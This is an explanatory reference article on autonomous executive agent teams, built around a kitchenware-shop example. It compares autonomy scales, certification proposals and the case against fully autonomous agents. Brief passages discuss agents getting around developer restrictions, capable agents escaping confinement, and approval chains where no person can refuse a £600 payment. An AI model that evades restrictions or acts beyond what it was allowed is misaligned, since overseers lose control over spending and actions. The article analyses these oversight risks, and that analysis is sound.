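# Autonomous executive agent teams: what they are, how they differ from copilots and single-task agents, and when they could be allowed to act

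## Copilots, single-task agents and agent teams

An autonomous executive agent team is a group of AI agents that makes and carries out decisions across several parts of an organisation, such as pricing, purchasing, hiring and finance. An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose and take actions through tools, in pursuit of a goal someone has set. "Executive" refers to the kind of decision a chief executive makes. The heads of finance, marketing and operations usually want different things, and the chief executive has to decide what the company will do. An executive agent team would make some of these decisions and act on them.

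Most business AI does much less than an autonomous executive team. A copilot helps with a person's work on request, while the person plans and decides. A single-task agent completes one kind of job, such as fixing software bugs, and makes no decisions about the rest of the business. Even software developers have not all moved beyond copilots. In survey figures from the OECD's February 2026 working paper *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations*, reported by the advertising trade publication PPC Land, about half of developers used AI agents or planned to, 38% had no such plans, and the rest used AI only as a copilot or for autocompletion. Adoption at large companies has been uneven. Vishnyakova (2026), in *Context Engineering*, cites KPMG's tracking survey of 130 senior US executives, in which agent deployment rose from 11% in the first quarter of 2025 to 42% in the third.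 It fell to 26% in the fourth quarter, as leaders turned from pilots to systems fit for daily use.

### From a language model to an agent

A language model takes in text (and increasingly images and sound) and produces output. It cannot log in to a sales database or pay a supplier. Vishnyakova calls it "a brain without hands". This description also applies to models that can request the use of a tool, because the request is only text that names a function and the values to pass to it. Other software has to read the request, call the function and return the result to the model.

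The agent is that other software together with the model. In Vishnyakova's account, it has an orchestrator, which controls what happens next; tools, which connect to databases, email, payment systems or a browser; memory, which keeps a record across steps and sessions; and policies, which set what the agent may do and when it must pass a matter to a person. A company can swap one model for another and keep everything else. The company also writes the policies and grants the access, so Vishnyakova holds the company that owns the agent accountable for its actions.

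The parts work as a loop. Suppose someone asks an agent why orders for a kettle have dropped. The orchestrator sends the model the question, a list of tools and any relevant memory. The model outputs a request for ninety days of orders. The orchestrator checks that the policies allow this, runs the query and adds the result to the model's next input. The next output might be a request for the stock record, and the one after that a request for competitors' prices. The loop continues until the model produces an answer or the loop reaches a step limit. In a common version of this loop, which engineers call ReAct (for "reason" and "act"), an observation follows each action. *Building effective agents*, a developers' guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, stresses that at every step the agent needs an observation from outside the model, such as a tool's result, to assess its progress.

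*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) notes that developers can in theory turn any language model into an agent by adding the right surrounding software, but that this doesn't by itself make the agent competent. Vishnyakova describes a further problem in long tasks of 20 to 50 steps, where logs and stale results build up in the model's input until its output reflects an outdated picture of the situation.

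Anthropic calls a system a workflow if a programmer has set its steps in advance (write the marketing copy, then translate it), even if it calls a model many times. It keeps "agent" for systems in which the model directs its own process and use of tools. A company can read a workflow's steps before it runs, but an agent chooses its steps as it works, so the company has to control it through permissions and limits. *AI Agent Systems* (2026), a survey, lists the distinction between "agent" and "agentic workflow" among the terms that the field has yet to standardize.

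### How several agents work together

An agent team is two or more agents with separate roles that share information and work towards a common objective. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes an example in Claude Code, a programming tool whose team feature is experimental and off by default. One session, the lead, splits the work into tasks, starts the other agents (the "teammates") and combines their findings. Each teammate has its own context window, the running text of what it has read and done, so one teammate's findings do not automatically reach another.

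The agents share information through mailboxes and a task list. Each agent's mailbox is a file to which the others write messages. The task list marks every task as pending, in progress or completed. A teammate can take the next free task without waiting for the lead, unless that task depends on unfinished work. A file lock stops two teammates from claiming the same task at once. Other products divide the coordination differently. aiXplain, which sells tools for building agents, gives its teams a planner that breaks down the goal, an orchestrator that routes the tasks, and an inspector that checks quality at the input, at each step and at the output.

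An approval step in such a system may involve less review than its name suggests. When the lead is in planning mode, a new teammate has to submit a plan before it changes anything. According to Anthropic's documentation, the software approves that plan as soon as it arrives, and the lead does not review it. The permission prompts that govern the teammate's edits and commands provide the real check. Anyone assessing an agent team would want to ask whether each step marked "approval" on its diagram includes a review, and if not, where the check happens.

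Teams also cost more, since every teammate is a separate running copy of the model. Anthropic recommends a single session, or helpers that only report back, for sequential work and work with many dependencies. This advice is about code, but it raises a doubt about executive teams, because a company's decisions also depend heavily on each other. For example, the price a company sets depends on how much stock it has, the stock it can buy depends on its cash, and its cash depends on the price.

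### One request, handled in three ways

Take an invented online shop for kitchenware whose owner types "sales are falling, fix it".

A copilot would summarise the sales report, list some likely causes and perhaps draft an email to lapsed customers. It would leave the owner to decide which cause to believe, choose what to do and send the email. *The silicon boardroom*, an article on the business news site Domain-b, describes copilots as "fundamentally passive, waiting for human direction". That is fair, but many owners would want a copilot to wait for them.

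A single-task agent would do more without prompting than a copilot, but only in one area. An agent that manages the shop's advertising could raise bids, write new adverts, watch the clicks and adjust. It would treat falling sales as an advertising problem because advertising is all it can change. If sales are falling because the best-selling kettle is out of stock, the agent would spend money sending customers to a page where they can't buy it. Anthropic names customer support and coding as especially promising uses for agents, partly because both have clear criteria for success. Success at "fix sales" is harder to judge, even though sales can be measured, because a shop can raise the figure for a month by selling at a loss.

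In an agent team, a coordinating agent would send the question to several others. The marketing agent reports that visitor numbers are steady but fewer visitors buy. The purchasing agent finds that the kettle supplier is three weeks late. The finance agent reports that there is enough cash for six weeks. The marketing agent proposes a 15% discount on everything, but the finance agent opposes it because the profit margin is too small. The purchasing agent has found a second supplier that charges more but can deliver on Friday. The coordinating agent decides to place a small order with the second supplier and discount only the toasters.

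Teams differ in what they do with the result. If the team gives it to the owner as a recommendation, it has done planning, which means gathering information, comparing options and recommending a decision. Nothing outside the system has changed yet. If the team places the order and changes the prices, it has moved to execution, which means putting a decision into effect. The analysis may be identical in both cases, but a bad order loses the owner money, while a bad recommendation wastes some reading time.

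### What the surveys mean by "agent"

Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, find no widely accepted definition of an agent and trace the disagreement back to the term's first use in computer science in the 1970s. They compare OpenAI, which defines agents by what they do for the customer ("systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf"), with Anthropic, which defines them by how they work (the model directs its own process). Lassiter and Bent propose assessing a system on five dimensions instead of deciding whether or not it is an agent: interaction with its environment, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and consistency over time. *The Term ‘Agent’ Has Been Diluted* (2025) describes the same lack of agreement and warns that it will cause trouble for policy as well as for research.

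"Agentic AI" is harder to define, because the sources disagree on whether it requires more than one agent. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, a summary of its working paper, treats an AI agent as a single system that perceives and acts with some autonomy, and says that "agentic AI" generally means several co-ordinated agents pursuing complex objectives over longer periods. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026) reports that popular usage distinguishes the two terms in much the same way. Inria (2026), the French research institute for computing, lists multi-agent collaboration among the characteristics common to all the definitions it reviews. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (2026) instead defines the term by the degree of autonomy and the ability to formulate goals, so a single agent could qualify. *Architecting Agentic Communities using Design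 Patterns* (2026) tries to accommodate both views by dividing the multi-agent category into two tiers, one for individual goal-pursuing agents and one for coordinated groups of agents and people.

Osmond and Jego (2026), in *Mind The Gap*, think it is a mistake to define agentic AI as requiring several agents. They compared eleven official and academic frameworks with the technical documentation of six developers. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, reserves the term "agentic AI" for an orchestrator that coordinates several agents. Osmond and Jego reply that one model with tools and a loop already has everything that makes such systems risky, and that a rule based on the Supervisor's definition would not cover it. They seem to be right about risk, since a single agent with access to a company's bank account can empty it on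 its own.

*Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) quotes Singapore's official framework for agentic AI, which gives a working description but includes the caveat that "there is no consensus on what defines an agent".

### A label without a settled meaning

The phrase "autonomous executive agent team" has no settled definition. Searches for it and close variants turn up product names and a programming example. MetaCTO's *AI Exec Team* is a service that builds agents for roles such as chief marketing officer or chief operating officer, at $200,000 to $400,000 for the first one. MetaCTO says the service is not an autonomous AI chief executive and that a person approves every material action. *AI Executive Team by DELLIGHT.AI*, a launch listing on Product Hunt, describes a rival product with 19 agents, five of them with titles such as CEO and CFO. According to the listing, the agents refer a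 decision to the founder only when it exceeds their authority. The "autonomous startup team" from Agno, a framework for programmers, is a page of sample code.

Consultancies describe more ambitious versions of the idea. BCG imagines an "AI-only firm" with no employees and an AI chief executive, though it says no true AI-only firm exists yet. Its example is a fictional insurer whose launch causes a competitor's share price to fall sharply. Deloitte discusses how companies might organise people and agents together, and asks who will be in charge and how many agents one manager can answer for. These publications show how the idea reaches boardrooms, but they are not evidence that it works.

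### Four tests

The rest of this reference therefore uses its own working definition, under which a system counts as an autonomous executive agent team if it passes four tests.

- **Functions:** it handles decisions in at least two functions, a function being an area of an organisation's work with its own aims and powers, such as finance, marketing or staffing.
- **Roles:** it consists of at least two agents with separate roles.
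- **Trade-offs:** it settles conflicts between the functions.
- **Execution:** it has authority to carry out at least some of its decisions without a person approving each one.

The functions test is separate from the roles test, though the two are easy to confuse because both involve counting. The number of agents in a system doesn't determine how many functions it covers, since one agent can cover every function in a company and a hundred agents can share one task.

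A Claude Code team with standing permission to edit files shows why the functions test is needed. It has several agents with separate roles, and it acts, but all its work is software development. Strictly, it also fails the trade-offs test, because a team with one function has no trade-offs between functions to settle, but it qualifies in every other respect. Different job titles don't show that agents cover different functions. *OrgAgent* (2026) organises its agents like a company, with a chief executive, a chief technology officer and a chief operating officer, alongside a drafter and a reviewer, but they all work on the same problem. The "chief operating officer" doesn't run operations; it considers how efficiently the group is solving that problem.

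Under the roles test, a single agent that sets a small shop's prices, orders its stock, draws up the staff rota and pays the bills is not a team. It is a multi-function agent system, the term used here for one or more agents that handle at least two functions and settle the trade-offs between them. The distinction matters because agents in a team can have different information and really disagree, and because a team can fail in ways that a lone agent cannot, for instance when a message is lost. The benchmark in *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (Dai, Peng and colleagues, 2026) has a chief executive and four advisers, but in the version they ran, a single model wrote the advisers' views and the final decision in one pass. They chose this deliberately, to study how advice is weighed without the complications of communication between agents. Osmond and Jego's objection still applies, and the roles test should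 not be read as a safety threshold, because a lone agent that runs a whole shop may need limits just as tight as a team's.

The trade-offs test excludes a company that has simply bought a lot of agents. One agent might bid for advertising, another order stock and a third issue refunds, each on its own authority and with no link to the others. The advertising agent can then launch a promotion in the same week that the purchasing agent runs down the stock, even though both are doing their jobs properly. Dai and colleagues wrote scenarios that show what settling such conflicts involves. The finance chief looks after liquidity and protection against losses, the technology chief wants to build capability, the operations chief worries about disruption, and the marketing chief sees demand that will soon pass. Each has private information and states a condition under which they would oppose the plan.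 The chief executive must still move money between business units. One failure that Dai and colleagues identify is "single-advisor capture", in which the final plan follows one adviser and drops the rest. A system that tends to do this appears to settle conflicts between functions but does little to resolve them.

The last criterion is execution. *From Bits to Boardrooms* (2025) presents BusiAgent, a framework in which agents in a company-like hierarchy coordinate across and between levels to turn operational data into strategic advice. As described, it fails only this criterion, because its output is insight for executives to use. MetaCTO's service also fails it, at least for actions that count as material, so the result depends heavily on how "material" is defined. The DELLIGHT.AI product would meet it if it works as its listing implies, because a rule that refers decisions above the agents'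 authority to the founder suggests that the agents make the other decisions themselves. However, a launch listing is weak evidence of what a product does, and this one does not state the limits of the agents' authority.

A company would have to write down those limits before it let a team act. A decision right is the recognised power to settle a given kind of question, up to a stated limit. Bounded execution is execution allowed only within limits set in advance on money, type of action, time and reversibility. The kitchenware shop might let its agents place orders of up to £500 with approved suppliers, and change any price by up to 10% if the owner can reverse the change the same day. The owner would keep control of hiring, borrowing and new contracts. Under these rules the team passes the execution test, even though the owner still makes most of the decisions that could put the shop out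 of business.

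## A five-level scale of agent autonomy

The owner of the kitchenware shop could give the same agents very different amounts of freedom. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes a scale that ranks agents by the role left for the user. It defines autonomy as the extent to which developers have designed an agent to operate without its user's involvement. The user is whoever makes the initial request, whether a person or another agent. The product examples below follow the paper's placements as of June 2025.

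| Level and user's role | Who plans | How the user can intervene | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The user | Directs the work throughout; the agent acts only on request or after approval | Microsoft Copilot |
| 2. Collaborator | The user and the agent together | Edits the plan and the agent's work; takes over at any point | OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent |
| 3. Consultant | The agent, with the user's advice | Answers questions, asks for changes, pauses the work | Gemini Deep Research, a research tool |
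| 4. Approver | The agent | Approves or refuses certain actions; supplies missing items such as passwords | Devin, a coding agent |
| 5. Observer | The agent | Reads the activity log; can only switch the agent off | The AI Scientist, an experimental research system |

### Clearing the toasters at each level

Feng and colleagues explain the levels by giving one agent the same request five times, with its model and tools held constant. The method also works for a business decision. Suppose the shop has 400 toasters in stock, sells about 40 a month and has a standing order for 50 more each month. The owner types "clear the excess toasters by the end of March". The decision involves price, advertising and reorders, which affect each other. A deep discount sells toasters quickly but uses up the margin that would have paid for adverts, and neither discounts nor adverts help much while the supplier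 keeps sending 50 a month.

At level 1 the owner makes the plan. She decides to start with the price, asks the agent how last year's discount went, and settles on 20% off. When she turns to the adverts, the agent drafts one. It may also point out the standing order and suggest cancelling it, but it does nothing until she agrees. She makes the choices that depend on her preferences, such as whether she minds the shop looking like a discount store. Feng and colleagues think this level suits expert work in which mistakes have serious consequences, and people who are still learning the job.

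At level 2 the agent drafts a plan covering price, adverts and reorders, and the owner edits it. She talks to the supplier herself, because she has known him for years, and gives the agent the rest. They work in parallel, and each can see what the other has done. When she notices that the agent is paying far too much for clicks, she takes over the campaign and fixes it. A level-2 product has to let her take over the campaign and hand it back.

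A level-3 agent makes the plan and carries out most of it, consulting her for information it lacks. It might ask whether she would rather have the cash by the end of March or protect her margin, and she might reply that she needs the cash but won't sell below cost. The agent may give her no way to take over, in which case she can pause it and tell it to redo the adverts but can't rewrite them herself. The timing of its questions matters a lot, because asking about margins is not much use after the discount has gone live.

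At level 4 the owner has most of her influence before the work starts, when she lists the actions that need her approval, which might include selling below cost and changing a supplier contract. The agent shows her its plan but does not wait for comments. It cuts the price by 25%, moves the month's advertising money to toasters, and stops for approval only before cancelling the standing order, because the supplier charges £600 for cancellation. If she refuses, it proposes something else, perhaps halving the order. Feng and colleagues recommend this level for work with many small decisions, where a wrong one does little damage. They do not settle how an agent would recognise a consequential action that the user forgot to list, or how to stop users from approving things without thinking.

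At level 5 the agent cancels the order and pays the fee. The owner can read about it in the log, but her only control is a switch that stops everything. Suppose she uses it after the agent has cut the price but before it has cancelled the order. The shop is now selling toasters at 25% off with 50 more on the way, and no agent is managing either. Feng and colleagues also leave open what should happen after someone uses the switch, and a business with outstanding orders would need to know that before it started using such an agent.

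A level-1 agent is a copilot, a term Feng and colleagues also use. Agents at levels 2 to 5 can carry out some steps without approval for each one, so a team at any of these levels could pass the execution test. The test therefore covers both teams whose owner works alongside the agents all day and teams whose owner reads the log once a week.

### Autonomy, capability and agency

The toaster agent had the same model and tools at every level. It illustrates the central claim of Feng and colleagues, that developers decide how autonomous an agent is and a more capable agent doesn't have to be more autonomous. Capability is how well an agent performs its tasks, which researchers usually measure with benchmarks. An agent that must consult its user before every action has low autonomy even if it is very capable, and a mediocre agent can have high autonomy if its job is simple enough.

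They also separate autonomy from agency, although other writers often use the words interchangeably. They define agency as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, where "intention" means only an impetus to act. In practice, an agent's tools determine much of its agency. An agent that can use only a calculator has little agency, but it has high autonomy if it runs in the background all day unsupervised. An agent with dozens of tools that keeps asking for feedback has more agency and less autonomy.

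Given this distinction, the shop's owner can limit an agent either by removing its access to the supplier's ordering system or by requiring her approval for each order. Removing access is probably more dependable, since it works even when she is too busy to read what she approves, but someone then has to place the orders by hand.

Usage data from Claude Code gives the separation of autonomy from capability some support. Anthropic measured how long the tool works before it stops, and looked at the extreme end of the distribution, the 99.9th percentile. This rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. If capability alone explained the rise, the figure should have jumped whenever a new model came out, but it climbed smoothly across releases. Anthropic suggests that users were also coming to trust the tool, giving it more ambitious work and benefiting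 from improvements to the product. (The figure fell somewhat after mid-January, while the number of users was doubling.)

These are the longest sessions of one coding tool, and duration is only a rough guide to autonomy, because a slow agent also runs for a long time. The data suggests that users strongly influence the level of autonomy. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, experienced users move towards approving actions automatically, though they also interrupt more often when something looks wrong. If a developer ships a level-1 product and a user turns on automatic approval, the product no longer operates at level 1.

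### Earlier scales and what they measure

Engineers were ranking automation long before language models existed. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank described ten levels of control for undersea vehicles that people operate from a distance. At one end a person does the job, and at the other a computer decides whether to do it and whether to tell anyone. Sheridan and Verplank distinguished a computer that waits for approval from one that announces its action and leaves time for someone to stop it. (Sheridan later worked with Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens on a model that rates each stage of a task separately, from gathering information to acting.)

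The five-level scale has no obvious place for an agent that acts unless someone objects, though this arrangement would suit many business decisions. For example, the toaster agent could announce a price cut at noon and make it at six if the owner hadn't objected. Lassiter and Bent set the scale by Feng and colleagues beside a four-level OECD scale that does include this arrangement and calls it "human-on-the-loop".

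The best-known scale comes from SAE International (formerly the Society of Automotive Engineers), which ranks driving automation from level 0, where the driver does everything, to level 5, where the car needs no driver under any conditions. At level 3 the car drives itself in some conditions, but the driver must be ready to take control. At level 4 it drives itself in specified conditions and needs no driver to step in. Regulators of autonomous vehicles have used these levels, which helps to explain why writers on AI agents keep adapting them. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) gives a level-5 example close to an autonomous executive, a "digital agronomist" that decides on planting, irrigation, pest control and harvesting, deals with machinery and supply chains, and revises its long-term strategy with no human oversight. However, it is a single agent, and Mirsky offers it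 as an illustration of the level.

Morris and colleagues (2023), writing about artificial general intelligence, named their levels after the role of the AI: tool, consultant, collaborator, expert and agent. The two scales use "consultant" differently. For Morris and colleagues it is an AI that takes a substantive role only when a person calls on it, whereas for Feng and colleagues it is a person who advises an agent that does most of the work. According to Lassiter and Bent, the Morris scale also links higher autonomy to progress in capability, a link that Feng and colleagues want to break.

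*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) also adapts the driving levels, but makes autonomy one of four dimensions. Its autonomy levels run from A.0, a system that depends entirely on its principal (the person or group it acts for), to A.5, a system that can perform all tasks without oversight or control. At A.3, the system does most tasks independently but relies on the principal for critical decisions. At A.4, it does every task by itself in certain circumstances, and the principal oversees it otherwise.

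The other dimensions are efficacy (how much the agent can change in its environment, and how much that environment matters), goal complexity, and generality. A Waymo self-driving car scores A.4 for autonomy but only G.2 for generality, because it can drive without human control but can't do anything else. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools both score A.3 for autonomy, but AlphaGo's efficacy is far lower because it can't affect anything outside a game of Go.

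Such a profile describes an executive team better than a single number can. The team needs generality because it makes decisions across several functions. It also has to settle trade-offs between those functions, which is close to what Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call high goal complexity, where success depends on balancing and sequencing many subgoals. Its authority to execute involves both autonomy and efficacy, as in their contrast between a financial adviser that can only recommend trades and one that can carry out transactions worth millions.

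However, they score efficacy in a way that is awkward for office work. They divide environments into simulated, physical, and "mediated" ones, where the agent can affect the world only through people. An agent that transfers £20,000 to a supplier fits none of these well. They place Claude 3.5 Sonnet's computer operations mostly in the mediated category but accept that some act more directly. A company using the scheme would probably want to score payments and contracts separately.

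The same level number can mean different things on different scales. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 widely used agents and includes only agents with at least "intermediate" autonomy. This is level A.3 on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, which the index treats as equivalent to level 2 on the user-role scale. A supplier that advertises a "level 3 agent" without naming the scale therefore tells the buyer very little.

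### Certificates and assisted evaluation

A buyer would also want assurance that the stated level is true. Feng and colleagues propose an autonomy certificate, a digital document that sets the highest level at which an agent may operate with a given model, prompts, tools and environment. The developer first writes an "autonomy case", an argument, backed by evidence, that the agent behaves at a certain level and no higher. The developer then sends the case and a working copy of the agent to an outside body, which could be a government institute, a nonprofit or a company. That body runs its own private tests. It issues the certificate if the agent behaves as the case claims, and otherwise asks for a revised agent or case.

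The certificate stays with the agent's metadata so other developers and agents can read it. Feng and colleagues think this would help people assemble teams. If every agent in a team is at level 1, they all wait for someone to assign them work, while agents that are all at level 5 may hardly communicate, and people will find the team hard to steer or audit. Feng and colleagues expect a mixture of levels, or a group of level-2 agents, to work better.

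Any change to the agent's specifications or environment can invalidate the certificate. If the shop gave its advertising agent access to the supplier's ordering system, the developer would have to apply again, although Feng and colleagues would allow a faster review for minor updates. This seems right in principle, because a new tool can change what an agent does, but it could be slow because the certificate also covers prompts, which businesses adjust often.

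The outside body needs a way to measure autonomy, because ordinary benchmarks measure capability. Feng and colleagues describe an "assisted evaluation", in which a user is available to help while the agent works and the tester looks for the least help the agent needs to succeed. The tester first chooses a threshold for success, T. In an invented example, the agent must clear excess stock from ten simulated shops. If T is 80%, the agent passes if it clears at least 80% of the excess in every shop.

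1. The agent works alone. It reaches 80% in six shops out of ten, which is not enough for level 5.
2. The user now approves or refuses actions when the agent asks, as at level 4, and writes down each intervention. The agent reaches 80% in eight shops.
3. The user also answers questions and gives preferences, as at level 3. In one shop the user mentions that the manufacturer is about to discontinue the product, so the agent stops holding out for a better price. It now reaches 80% in all ten.
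4. The tester reads the record of what the user did, compares it with the descriptions of the levels, and assigns level 3.

Testing an agent that needed the most help would take five rounds. To save money, the tester can start at the level they expect, then move towards less help if the agent succeeds or more if it fails.

This procedure partly measures capability, which Feng and colleagues wanted to keep separate from autonomy. It works for a capable agent designed to ask for approval, since that agent will stall in the first round, when no one is there to approve anything. But a poor agent built to do everything alone will fail the first round because it runs the shops badly, and a tester who then helps it to succeed would put it at level 3 or below. In a real shop, it will still act alone, and badly. Agents like this are the most important ones for certification to catch. To do so, the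 tester would have to record what the agent does without permission as well as how much help it needs to do well.

### The case against full autonomy

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should not build the top level. All four work at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They collected claims about agents from research, industry surveys, product marketing and news reports, and sorted them under fourteen values, including privacy, efficiency and safety. For each value, they considered how the benefits and risks change as people give up more control.

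They conclude that risks to safety, security and privacy rise with autonomy. An agent can combine individually harmless steps into something harmful, and with broad access it can delete files or spend money as its user could, without setting off any alarm. For efficiency and assistance, they expect benefits and risks to grow together. They find no clear benefit in full autonomy and many foreseeable harms, and they prefer "semi-autonomous" systems over which people keep some control.

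Mitchell and colleagues' argument depends on what "fully autonomous" means. Their scale ranks systems by how much of the program the model controls, rather than by the user's role. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. Higher up, the model chooses between branches of the program, then which functions to call, and then when to continue and when to stop. A fully autonomous agent writes and runs new code, beyond any constraints set in advance. Mitchell and colleagues draw the line there because an agent that writes its own code might get around the developer's restrictions in a way the developer didn't foresee. At the lower levels, the developer controls the code that the agent can reach and can, for instance, block contact with third parties.

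The toaster agent at level 5 falls below that line. If it can only change prices, buy adverts and manage orders through functions that the developer wrote, Mitchell and colleagues would call it a "multi-step agent", even though the owner can do nothing except switch it off. Their ban would not cover it, but at least some of their reasons for the ban would still apply, because the agent could run up large losses through those functions.

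Their best-known example supports the same conclusion. In 1980, they write, computers wrongly indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews ran to their stations before people compared the different warning systems and found the error. Those computers were not writing their own code, so the case supports keeping a person between a warning and a catastrophic response even when the machine is simple.

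The evidence is also weaker than the conclusion. Mitchell and colleagues give reasoned judgements about each value but don't measure how often agents at different levels cause harm. They themselves list gains from greater autonomy, such as faster work and less need for guidance, so "no clear benefit" must mean that systems under partial control can deliver most of those gains. That is plausible, but they mostly assert it. Advocates of artificial general intelligence expect it to help with problems such as climate change and hunger. Mitchell and colleagues reply that if anyone builds such a system, people should still keep some control over it.

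Feng and colleagues agree that the risks of level 5 may outweigh the benefits in most cases, since small errors compound when no one can correct them. They allow for two exceptions. One is work in which a person's intervention would make the result worse, for example because the information is too complex for them to follow. The other is a closed environment, such as a simulation, in which the agent's actions can't affect the outside world. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel similarly consider full autonomy undesirable unless people have completely contained the system's effects, robustly aligned it and limited its capabilities. They add that safety researchers worry that very capable agents could escape such confinement.

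The closed-environment exception would cover a simulated company, but not a shop with customers. A business that wanted level 5 for real decisions would have to rely on the other exception and show that its managers' interventions do more harm than good. It might be able to show this for advertising bids, if it sets thousands of them an hour. Such evidence is much harder to imagine for hiring or borrowing, where decisions are few and their results take months to appear.

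### Placing a team on the scale

Feng and colleagues meant the scale to cover teams of agents as well as single agents, so their definition of a user includes other agents. In their example, a person asks a chatbot a medical question and the chatbot passes it to a specialist agent. The person is the chatbot's user, and the chatbot is the specialist's user.

In the shop example, the owner gives the toaster request to a coordinating agent, which passes parts of it to a pricing agent, an advertising agent and a purchasing agent. Each of these must get the coordinator's approval for any consequential action. The purchasing agent asks whether it may pay the £600 cancellation fee, and the coordinator approves a second later. All three are level-4 agents, with the coordinator as their attentive user. But the coordinator itself is at level 5, so the owner finds out about the fee from the log. No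 person had the chance to refuse it, although anyone who checked the purchasing agent's certificate would have seen the word "approver". An approval may not even involve an agent's attention. In Claude Code's teams, for example, the software grants plan approvals automatically.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's own agents by risk, adopts the five levels but rates autonomy in relation to the agent's "human user". This is an improvement, but the purchasing agent has no human user of its own. For each kind of action, an assessor would have to follow the chain of requests upwards until they reached a person who could have refused before the action took effect. If there is no such person, the action is at level 5, whatever the levels of the agents in the chain.

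A team can also be at different levels for different functions. The owner might let the agents run the advertising at level 5, change prices at level 4, share the reorders with her at level 2 and help with hiring only at level 1. *Empowering Biomedical Discovery with AI Agents* (2024), which has its own scale for laboratory agents, rates each area of the work separately and uses the lowest rating as the overall level, so an agent at level 3 in experiments but level 2 in reasoning counts as level 2. This makes sense as a measure of ability, because weak reasoning can spoil a good experiment. It would be misleading as a guide to risk, because the shop's team would be rated level 1 while it spent the advertising budget unsupervised. A company would do better to keep a separate level for each function.

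Even when each function has its own autonomy level, agents in one function can affect decisions in another. If the advertising agents sell every toaster in a weekend, the owner has to decide about an urgent reorder on Monday morning, with customers waiting and only one supplier able to deliver. She is still a collaborator on reorders, but the advertising agents have made most of the decision for her.

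The level does not measure risk either, as Feng and colleagues concede. Some AI companies' safety frameworks treat an agent's ability to complete certain tasks alone, such as earning its own revenue, as a threshold for concern. A level-4 agent that needs only one simple approval to earn money is about as risky as a level-5 agent that earns it alone, but such a framework may rate the level-4 agent as safer because it fails without help. In the toaster example, the main difference between level 4 and level 5 is the owner's answer about the £600 fee. Her answer protects her only if she knows, when she gives it, what the cancellation costs and what else she could do with the toasters.

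## Open Executive: a team of agents that advises

SenteLabsAI's *OpenExecutive* is an open-source program that offers its user a "virtual executive team". The user talks to one AI executive, and eight specialist agents for fields such as finance, law and marketing supply the material for its answers. It covers as much of a company as an autonomous executive team would, but its output is advice.

Downes (2026), in *SenteLabsAI/OpenExecutive*, repeats a story that spread with the program, in which a chief executive fired his developers to replace them with AI and they responded by building an AI that replaces chief executives. The story may be true, but there is little evidence for it. TechRadar's *It allows workers to experiment with the same logic*, an opinion piece, notes that no one in the online discussion has named the employer, and that the project's own materials don't present the program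 as revenge for a particular firing.

The release date is also uncertain. The program was public by 27 August 2026, when Downes published a piece about it and Blanco (2026) published another, *CEO despidió developers*. The code may have been on the code-sharing site GitHub for some time before then.

### From a question to a recommendation

According to Blanco, who draws on the project's documentation, a user's question goes first to an orchestrator, by default one of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models, which decides which of the eight specialists to consult. Each specialist can search a built-in collection of the kind of material taught on a business degree, and a second collection of whatever the company has uploaded, such as its financial model or strategy papers. The orchestrator then merges the specialists' answers into one, which is all the user sees.

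Once the user has the answer, a background process extracts the decisions and advice from it and saves them in a database. The next session opens with a summary of the program's earlier recommendations. A scheduler also sends reminders about time-sensitive matters without being asked.

The program is free, but a company that uses Claude pays for each request. It can avoid that cost by running another model on its own computers. The project describes the program as a senior adviser with "Harvard MBA-level knowledge", a phrase Downes quotes with some irony. Job titles and a store of textbook material don't show that the advice is good. To find out, someone would have to give a single model the same questions and company documents and see whether the eight specialists did better. Blanco expects the program to help with analysis, such as financial forecasts and contract review, but to do badly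 where a chief executive matters most, such as in a crisis or a face-to-face negotiation.

### Whether it can act

The published descriptions suggest that Open Executive only makes recommendations. TechRadar calls it an executive adviser that cannot sign documents or accept responsibility for a company, so a person has to decide whether to follow its advice. Blanco lists connections to Slack, email, Telegram, Discord and Google Chat, but presents them as ways for people to write to the program from tools they already use. The scheduler starts conversations unprompted, which a copilot normally doesn't do, but these are reminders.

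Anyone installing the program would still want to check which addresses it can email, because the effect of a message depends on who receives it. Software that emails the owner advice to order 200 kettles could place the order itself if it could also email the manufacturer.

As its developers describe it, OpenExecutive therefore passes the functions and roles tests, passes the trade-offs test in a limited sense because the orchestrator has to turn conflicting answers into one recommendation, and fails the execution test. Its Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone modify it, so a company could connect it to an online shop and let it change prices without approval. The company would then have an autonomous executive team made of the same eight specialists, possibly under the same name.

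### Four stages of automation

A price change takes several steps, and a company can automate some of them without automating the rest. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens set out the standard way of dividing such work in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000). They split it into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and implementing that decision. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. A photocopier that sorts and staples, for example, automates part of the last stage, while a person still decides what to copy. (The five autonomy levels, by contrast, describe how involved the user is.)

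OpenExecutive automates the four stages unevenly. It does part of the acquiring, because it searches the company's documents, but someone has to upload them first. It does most of the analysis. For the decision stage, Parasuraman and colleagues used a ten-level scale. OpenExecutive is at level 4, where the computer suggests one option. At level 5, the computer also carries out that option if the person approves. The user may read a recommendation and agree with it at either level, but at level 4 she then has to change the price herself.

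The four-stage model describes one operator working with one machine, such as an air traffic controller with a computer. A company needs some further steps, because its departments want different things and because other people rely on what it promises. With these added, a decision passes through eight steps:

1. **Acquire** the relevant information.
2. **Analyse** it within each function.
3. **Reconcile** the functions where their conclusions conflict.
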